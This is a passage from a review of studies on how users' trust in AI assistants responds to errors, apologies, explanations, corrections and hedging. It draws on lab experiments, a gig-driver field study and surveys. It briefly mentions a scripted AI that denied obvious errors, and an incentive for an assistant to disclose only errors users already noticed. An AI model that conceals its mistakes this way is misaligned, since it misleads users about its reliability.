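Participants rated their trust after every block on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7. The bad block lowered the average from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Better answers alone then restored only part of the lost trust. The table shows how far each group's final trust differed from that of the group that read nothing, adjusted for earlier ratings. Its figures are calculated from the differences between groups that Pareek and colleagues report.

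| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |

Only the update message raised trust above its level in the first block. Pareek and colleagues also count the apology as effective, but it reliably outperformed only the denial. Its advantage over saying nothing could be due to chance in either task alone, though the two tasks together weakly suggest a small real effect. The promise made no visible difference.

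Participants' comments suggest some reasons. Some took the apology as a sign of regret and gave the AI another chance, while others pointed out that an AI has no feelings and so cannot be sorry. Many had watched the AI mislabel ordinary shapes, so the denial seemed deceptive. Some thought the promise was empty. The update explained the errors to participants and gave them a reason to expect fewer.

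The update message should also work on someone who follows Bayes' rule, since the old model's record is much weaker evidence about its replacement. But the AI had not been updated. The researchers had programmed it to improve in the third block whichever message people read.

All five groups saw equally accurate answers, so their different levels of trust can't all have matched the AI's accuracy. The update and denial groups ended about one point apart in trust, more than the 0.7-point drop caused by eight wrong answers out of ten. Part of that gap may be reasonable, since an AI that denies obvious errors gives people a new reason to doubt it.

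The AI's accuracy recovered in every group, so the experiment can't show how long a message would maintain trust in an AI that kept making mistakes. One participant who had forgiven the AI after its apology lost trust again when it misidentified a cow. People would not notice such a mistake with an obscure animal.

### Explaining the cause

Unlike an apology, an explanation can change what an error implies about later answers. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested this in South Korea with 294 people who had invested in funds. Participants received three rounds of hypothetical investment advice and saw the result each time. The second recommendation lost money for some of them. Some then read an explanation that the loss came from the fall of the biotech sector, global interest rates and too much money in one place, along with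 a recommendation to spread investments.

The single bad recommendation accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust ratings, a large effect for a study of this kind. Han and Ko report that the explanation helped trust recover, and they report evidence that trust rose above its starting level.

It is uncertain how much of the recovery came from the explanation. In the published reviews of the first draft of Han and Ko's paper, one reviewer noted that trust seemed to have recovered fully in every group by the third round, with or without an explanation. Han and Ko later revised the paper. A conference abstract from the American Council on Consumer Interests, ACCI (2026), describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that explanations restored between 79% and 92% of the lost trust, satisfaction and willingness to rely on the adviser. This partial recovery is hard to reconcile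 with a rise above the starting level unless the two reports measured recovery differently.

People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation. They may have been better at judging whether the explanation made sense. They also had more trust to regain, so some of the difference in recovery would have appeared even if the explanation had worked equally well for everyone.

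How much trust an explanation should restore depends partly on whether the user believes it. Take the user whose belief that her assistant is well calibrated fell from 80% to 40% after one confident error. Suppose the assistant blames a change that would have misled a well-calibrated assistant as often as a poorly calibrated one. If she is sure this is true, her belief should return to 80%. If she only half believes it, her belief should end up between 40% and 80%.

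A language model can write a plausible excuse for almost any mistake. If an overconfident assistant would give the same excuse as readily as a well-calibrated one, reading it should not change her belief at all, so she needs some way to check it. She can check "I was using the summer timetable" by looking up when the hours changed. From it she can also tell which other answers to doubt, such as the opening times of the castle and the swimming pool, and which not to. Han and Ko's explanations likewise described the limits of the advice as well as the cause of the loss. Such an explanation can be useful even if her overall trust does not change.

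### Corrections that reveal the mistake

A correction gives the user the right answer, but it also shows her that the earlier answer was wrong. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied this with a human adviser and an AI that checked the adviser's work. In a single scripted session, each of 157 participants played a student planning next year's courses. In half of the sessions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser missed it at first. Then either the adviser found the problem in a rule book, the adviser asked the AI to check the schedule, or the AI flagged the problem automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

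Participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7.

| How the mistake came to light | Sessions with no mistake | Sessions with a corrected mistake | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser checked a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| The adviser asked the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| The AI flagged it automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The mistake did no harm, but the adviser's trust rating still fell from 85 to 64 out of 100 when no AI was involved. The drops in the table are smaller where the AI took part, but with only about 26 people in each group, the differences between the drops could be due to chance.

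Participants did not trust the AI more when it had caught a mistake than when there had been no mistake to catch. Kim and colleagues suggest that the correction gives a "double signal", showing both that the process can recover from errors and that the adviser needed correcting. They add that the AI did not indicate how sure it was and was never wrong, so participants had little to judge it by and may have seen it as part of the procedure.

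An assistant that corrects its own answers is in the position of an adviser rather than a checker, so its user may trust it less after a correction than if she had never learned of the mistake. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment that seems to point the opposite way. In that experiment, by Cuadra and colleagues (2021), people thought much better of a voice assistant that corrected its own mistakes, but thought worse of it if it attempted a correction when there was no mistake.

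The two results are consistent if the effect of a correction depends on whether the user already knows about the mistake. The failures in the 2021 experiment included directions to the wrong place and the wrong kind of music, which users would notice themselves, so a correction could only help. The students in Kim and colleagues' study couldn't check the rules and learned of the mistake from the correction.

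Users of real assistants seldom learn the right answers, so corrections may be their main evidence that an assistant makes mistakes. Suppose two assistants are each wrong one time in ten, but only one reports the errors it finds. The user of that assistant will see more errors and trust it less, although her trust will be more accurate. A company that judged its assistant by trust ratings alone would have a reason to make it correct only the errors that users had already noticed.

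### Which errors people forgive

The kind of error also affects how much trust is lost. Baughan and colleagues collected 199 failures from 107 users of voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and sorted them into 12 kinds. They asked 268 other users to read one example of each kind and rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they would be in an assistant that had made the mistake. The table gives some of the average ratings of confidence in the assistant's ability to respond accurately.

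| What went wrong | Confidence in its ability |
|---|---|
| It kept listening after the user had finished | 39 |
| It didn't respond when called | 41 |
| It gave false information | 44 |
| It switched itself on by accident | 58 |
| It misread an ambiguous question | 63 |

People were least forgiving of failures that wasted their time and most forgiving of those they could understand or blame on themselves. One user asked how old Johnny Walker was, meaning the fighter, and the assistant answered with when the whisky company was founded.

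Of these failures, the false answers are the closest to confident errors. In one case, an assistant reported that a restaurant was open until 1am, and the user drove there to find that it had closed at 11:30pm. Among the 12 kinds of failure, those like this one were in the middle of the range for trust in the assistant's ability, but ranked last for trust that it would not cause harm. An apology or a promise hardly addresses that worry, but knowing when the next answer needs checking would.

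People rated imagined failures, so their ratings may not match how they behave after real ones. Baughan and colleagues also interviewed 12 users about failures they remembered. Many had stopped using the assistant for the task that went wrong, kept using it for simple things such as playing music, and later tried the harder task again. Users in this position don't need a message from the assistant to regain trust, because they see it succeed repeatedly at the easy tasks.

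This works only if success on easy tasks predicts success on hard ones. Pareek and colleagues' participants assumed that it did. Their odds of accepting the AI's answer about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high when it had just got a familiar one right, but their judgements about unfamiliar items were right only about half the time. Pareek and colleagues warn that this habit misleads people when an AI is much better at the tasks they can check than at those they can't. For example, an assistant that always plays the right song can win back users' trust in the opening hours it gives, even if those are unreliable.

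### Hedging more after a confident error

An assistant that has been sure of something false could respond by sounding less sure, but none of these repair experiments tested that. The closest evidence comes from a message that did the opposite. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the group that received a denial ended with the least trust, and one participant quoted the denial as including the words "I'm certain in my accuracy". But the denial also refused responsibility, so the claim of certainty may not explain the result.

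Whether more hedging would help depends on which answers the assistant hedges. Suppose an assistant gives 100 plain answers and 85 are right. It then starts to hedge 30 of them, and the user accepts the plain answers and checks the hedged ones. Each check costs her £5, and each wrong answer she accepts costs her £40.

| Wording | Plain answers right | Hedged answers right | Total cost to the user |
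|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 85% | – | £600 |
| 30 hedges placed at random | 85% | 85% | £570 |
| 30 hedges that cover 12 of the 15 errors | 96% | 60% | £270 |

Checking every answer would cost her £500, so she would do better to do that than to follow the random hedges. The well-placed hedges cut her costs by more than half. Part of the benefit is that she relies on the assistant less often, accepting 70 answers instead of 100, but she has good reason to trust the ones she accepts.

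The case for hedging more is strong if the assistant can tell which of its answers are doubtful. This fits research on witnesses, in which people believed speakers whose confident statements were all correct. But some models are poor at telling which of their answers are doubtful. In Sánchez's tests, models stated much the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, and extra hedges from such a model would be close to random.

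Even well-placed hedges would probably not fully restore trust at first. The trivia game with Marvin came close to testing this. Marvin's wording became perfectly reliable after its early confident errors, yet players still rejected some of its right answers. The game had no comparison group in which the confident errors continued, so it can't show how much the better wording helped.

A user may also take a sudden run of hedges as a sign that the assistant is worse than she thought, much as a correction exposed the adviser's mistake. Or she may like the assistant less, as players in the geography game liked the unconfident agent less.

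Hedging also slows the recovery of trust in the assistant's calibration, because hedged answers are weak evidence of how well calibrated it is. Using the figures from the earlier calculation, a well-calibrated assistant that answered every question confidently would need about nine answers, on average, to make up for one confident error. If it hedged half of its answers, it would need about 16.

A direct test would show everyone the same confident error after the same run of good answers. One group would then see the original wording, another would see extra hedges at random, and a third would see extra hedges mainly on wrong answers. The answers would be equally accurate in all three groups. Researchers would need to record how often people accepted plain and hedged answers separately, because a user's overall trust rating could stay the same while they learned to accept more of the plain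 answers and check more of the hedged ones.

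## Studies of real use over weeks and months

Almost all the experiments so far took place in one sitting. In ordinary use, days pass between answers, luck makes it harder to judge an answer by its outcome, and a user who loses patience can stop using the tool. Few studies follow people under these conditions. One that also varied how uncertain the tool sounded involved gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food in their own vehicles for companies such as Uber and DoorDash.

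### A schedule tool for gig drivers

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen and Sadeh (2025) recruited 51 drivers in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston through Gridwise, an app for gig drivers. Each driver was to use a scheduling tool on seven days within a two-week period. Drivers entered the hours when they were free and either a limit on their working hours or an earnings target. The tool estimated what they would earn in each hour of the week, then picked the free hours that would earn the most within the limit, or the fewest free hours needed to meet the target. On each day of the study, drivers received the schedule by email half an hour before their free time began and a short survey when it ended. They did not have to follow the schedule.

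The tool's estimates were simple averages of what drivers in the same city, on the same platforms, had earned in each hour during August 2023, though the researchers call the tool AI-based. The estimates did not change during the study, so any change in trust came from the drivers.

Each driver saw one of four versions of an earnings estimate, chosen at random. The first gave a single estimate for each hour and for the week. The second replaced the weekly total with daily totals, which added detail but no information about uncertainty. The third gave a low, an average and a high estimate. The fourth gave the same range but replaced the introductory wording "it is estimated that you will earn" with "On average, based on historical data, a driver following this schedule will earn".

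Drivers answered questions on a five-point scale before using the tool and after each day. The daily figures below cover only drivers who finished.

| Version | Started | Finished | Trust before use | Trust, day 1 | Trust, day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 13 | 6 | 3.34 | 3.56 | 3.89 |
| Daily totals | 14 | 10 | 3.63 | 3.03 | 3.73 |
| Range | 12 | 7 | 4.18 | 3.81 | 4.38 |
| Range with hedged wording | 12 | 11 | 3.37 | 3.24 | 3.58 |

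Ranges made a better first impression than single estimates, but the hedged wording cancelled the gain. Both differences are significant by the usual standard (p = 0.03 and 0.04), but neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the six possible comparisons among four groups.

Chen and Sadeh conclude that ranges also helped drivers maintain their trust over the week, but the evidence is thin. Trust grew by 0.10 points a day more with ranges than with the single estimate (p = 0.07), and by 0.11 more with daily totals (p = 0.04). They dismiss the growth with daily totals as too small to matter in practice, and the same objection applies to ranges. On a questionnaire about the whole week, the four groups did not differ reliably, and the drivers with single estimates gave the highest ratings.

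The hedge's effect on trust showed no clear sign of weakening or strengthening. Drivers who saw the hedge trusted the tool about 0.6 points less on day 1 than those who saw the range alone, and 0.8 points less on day 7. The groups had only 11 and 7 people, so this change is weak evidence that the effect grew.

Drivers also could not learn anything from the hedge, because the same sentence introduced every schedule. But the ranges could differ from hour to hour, so a driver could in principle have learned that a wide range meant an unpredictable hour.

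It is also unclear whether the hedged sentence expressed more doubt than the one it replaced, which already said "it is estimated". The main change was from "you" to "a driver". Chen and Sadeh suggest that this change did harm because a driver planning her own day has no use for a statement about other drivers.

The daily questions are another reason for caution, because none covered whether the driver believed the estimates. They covered whether the schedule was easy to follow, whether it gave all the information she needed, and whether she had followed it when unsure. Average trust among those who finished rose from 3.35 to 3.84 over the week, but some of that rise could come from getting used to the layout.

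### Two readings of the same drivers

An earlier version of the paper reported that drivers who saw the hedged wording trusted the tool least during the week but were more willing to rely on it than drivers who saw single estimates. The newest version no longer reports that advantage, and Chen and Sadeh write that the hedge reversed the gains in both trust and reliance that ranges had produced.

The two versions cover the same drivers but measure reliance differently. The earlier one records only whether a driver meant to rely on the tool at least as much the next day. The newer one scores the driver 1 if she meant to rely on it more, 0 if about the same, and −1 if she meant to rely on it less or did not complete the next day's activities. It also uses a different statistical model.

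The evidence that hedging lowered reliance comes mainly from day 6, the only day on which any two groups differed significantly. The hedged group averaged −0.18 that day and the range group 0.71. Comparing every pair of the four groups on each of six days gives 36 comparisons, and one or two of those would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

Eleven of the 12 drivers who saw hedged wording finished the week, compared with 7 of the 12 who saw only the range and 6 of the 13 who saw single estimates. The researchers had offered everyone the same $20 bonus for finishing. The difference between the hedged and range groups could easily be chance, while the difference between the hedged and single-estimate groups is harder to explain that way (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test, before any correction for multiple comparisons). People may have less reason to give up on a tool that promises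 less, although the study can't establish this.

Dropout also affects the trust ratings. More than half of the drivers with single estimates left, and if those who left were the least satisfied, the ratings from the six who remained make the single estimate look better than it was. This is hardly a problem in a nine-minute laboratory session, but it is serious over weeks because the people who lose the most trust are the most likely to stop answering questions about it.

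### Why earnings are poor feedback

Drivers find out what they earned every day, but those earnings are a noisy way to judge the tool. One driver said her earnings depended on which rides she accepted, and another said surges in demand could make a big difference. The estimates also described an average driver on the chosen platforms, which may not have fit the one participant who delivered by bicycle.

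Suppose the tool estimates $25 an hour for a driver who really averages $22, and her hourly earnings have a day-to-day standard deviation of $6. By the usual statistical standard, she would need about 31 days of driving to tell the $3 overestimate from bad luck, but the study gave drivers seven.

A driver would also have to remember both the tool's estimate and her earnings for the day, because the researchers lacked the data to show them side by side. The daily survey asked how the two compared "as far as you remember". When Chen and Sadeh interviewed seven of the drivers who finished, most could not recall whether their earnings had differed much from the estimates until the interviewer pressed them.

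Three of the seven drivers also spoiled the comparison by treating the estimates as goals. If a driver goes home when she reaches the $150 that the tool predicted, the estimate will look accurate that day, even if she could have made $200.

Drivers' judgements of accuracy still affected their trust, mostly at the start. On day 1, a driver who thought her earnings had been about the same as the estimate trusted the tool roughly 0.3 points more than one who did not. In the fitted model, this difference shrinks by 0.12 points a day, disappears by day 4 and then reverses. Bayes' rule would predict some shrinkage, since one more day should matter less to someone who has already seen several. The reversal may come from fitting a straight line, or from how the researchers defined accuracy. They counted a driver who earned more than the estimate as having found it inaccurate, though she had little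 reason to complain.

Three of the interviewees said the first day or two determined how willing they were to follow the schedule afterwards. Early experience also seems to have mattered for the players of the trivia game with Marvin.

One driver lost trust in the tool because of the range it showed, rather than any outcome. His target was $30 an hour, and the low end of the range for some hours was $4 or $5. He thought it was obvious that nobody would work for so little, and concluded that the tool was wrong. He was in the group with hedged wording, which said that the figures described drivers in general, but he did not consider that other drivers might have different habits. Interviewees who saw ranges nevertheless liked having them. One who always earned more than the average began to treat the average as his minimum.

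### Six months of solving problems with AI

The drivers' study lasted two weeks at most. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months to see whether their belief in AI answers kept pace with their ability to check them. They did not vary the AI's hedging or record how sure it sounded.

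At each survey, participants said how often AI answers to simple, difficult and complex problems were right, and whether they could check such answers themselves. They also worked on the same four mathematical problems each time and could consult ChatGPT. The problems ranged in difficulty from calculating 20% of 150 to finding the most profitable production plan under several constraints.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
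|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Use AI every day | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Think all or most AI answers to difficult problems are right | 42% | 72% | 73% |
| Say they can check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Think the solution to the hardest problem is right | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Say they can prove it is right | 67% | 64% | 80% |
| Solutions to the hardest problem that were right | 50% | 47% | 48% |

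On the general questions, belief in the AI and the ability to check it both rose between the first two surveys. Belief then held steady while the ability to check fell by 23 points. On the hardest problem, belief rose by 30 points, but the share of correct solutions did not change. If the figures are sound, people became more confident in AI-assisted answers without better grounds for it.

These figures are weak, however. Participation was voluntary, and some people left between surveys while others joined, so the changes may reflect who answered. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the third. The 18-point fall in checking ability from the first survey to the third amounts to about four people. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and call the results exploratory.

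The comparison between belief and accuracy on the hardest problem has another flaw, because the two figures seem to come from different sets of people. The belief percentages match 7 of 11 people in the first survey and 15 of 16 in the third, while the accuracy figures cover 20 and 23 answers. The paper is also inconsistent about accuracy in the third survey. Its summary table lists 13% of solutions as correct, which would make the gap between belief and accuracy much wider, but its count of answers gives 11 correct out of 23, or 48%.

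Nobody tested whether participants could check an answer. Although 80% said they could prove the hardest solution right, only 48% of solutions were right, so people's reports of their own checking ability may be no more reliable than their reports of the AI's accuracy. Participants may also have done some of the checking with the AI itself, as the share who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52% to 70%. An assistant that reviews its own answer, or an answer it helped write, may repeat the mistake, and the user will then count its agreement as confirmation.

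By the third survey, 39% of participants said they tackled hard problems by thinking first, then searching the internet and only then asking ChatGPT, up from 14% earlier in the six months. This habit could have helped them check ChatGPT's answers, since they would already have a source to compare them with.

### Errors that people remember

Neither study recorded individual errors in the assistant's answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations they had encountered in their own use. Of these people, 187 used language models. Hallucinations are false answers that sound plausible, and they often amount to confident errors.

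About two-thirds of the users had noticed at least one hallucination. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a great deal. The large share reporting no change fits the result of the betting game, where a single confident error had a small effect.

The 31% is not a measure of the long-term effect of errors in daily use, because the survey showed participants an example of a hallucination and some of them seem to have lost their trust on the spot. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Others described a slow decline, but they were recalling it, and nobody had measured their trust before the errors. People who had given up on language models would also be missing from these figures, since the researchers asked only users about trust.

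About 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter and "70-80%" when it had to be correct. This participant was probably describing reliance rather than trust, because an answer is no more likely to be right when nothing depends on it.

### What deployed assistants give users to learn from

Users can learn what an assistant's hedges mean only by finding out which answers were right, and most people seldom check. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Among Ryser and colleagues' own participants, 14% did not know whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. One participant had not noticed any but "can't rule out being affected".

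People don't check a representative sample of an assistant's answers. A sensible user checks the hedged ones and learns about errors in the plain ones only when something goes wrong. The more closely she follows the hedges, the less she learns about how accurate the plain answers are. Suppose an assistant gives 80 plain answers, of which 8 are wrong, and 20 hedged answers, of which 8 are wrong. The user checks all the hedged answers and correctly concludes that 60% of them are right. She notices only two of the other errors, so she believes 97.5% of the plain answers are right, when the true figure is 90%.

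A user can learn what a hedge means only if its meaning stays the same long enough, as the score's did in Li and Steyvers's experiment. Real assistants' hedges may be less consistent, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores meant different things on different kinds of question.

An unstable meaning harms her in more ways than by slowing her down. An assistant's wording might be informative in half of its conversations and uninformative in the other half, perhaps because the subject or the way she phrases her questions is different. The last column shows how many answers of each kind, plain and hedged, she would need to check to detect the difference reliably.

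| Conversations | Plain answers right | Hedged answers right | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording is informative | 96% | 50% | 11 |
| Wording is uninformative | 80% | 80% | – |
| Both kinds mixed equally | 88% | 65% | 50 |

If she can't tell the two kinds of conversation apart, she sees only the bottom row. She needs between four and five times as many checked answers to learn that hedges carry any information, and what she learns isn't true of either kind. At the earlier costs of £5 to check an answer and £40 for a wrong one, she should accept the plain answers, at an average cost of £4.80 each. But the plain answers she accepts in the uninformative conversations cost her an average of £8 each. If she could identify those conversations, she would check everything in them, and her average cost for a plain answer would fall to £3.30.

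More experience does not solve this problem. After a thousand answers she would know the bottom row very precisely and still lose money on half of her conversations. She would have to notice what separates the two kinds of conversation, such as the subject, and keep a record for each. If she noticed only after a year, most of what she remembered would be useless, because she would probably not recall which kind of conversation each answer came from. A change of model also gives her reason to discount her old evidence, but it happens all at once and may be announced.

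Many people also use several assistants. In the third survey by Hümmer and colleagues, every participant used ChatGPT, 35% also used Google's Gemini, 30% Perplexity, 26% Microsoft's Copilot and 22% Claude. The same stated confidence can mean different things from different assistants, as it did in Sánchez's chart-reading test, so users have to learn about each one separately. A user who splits her questions evenly between two assistants takes twice as long to learn about either.
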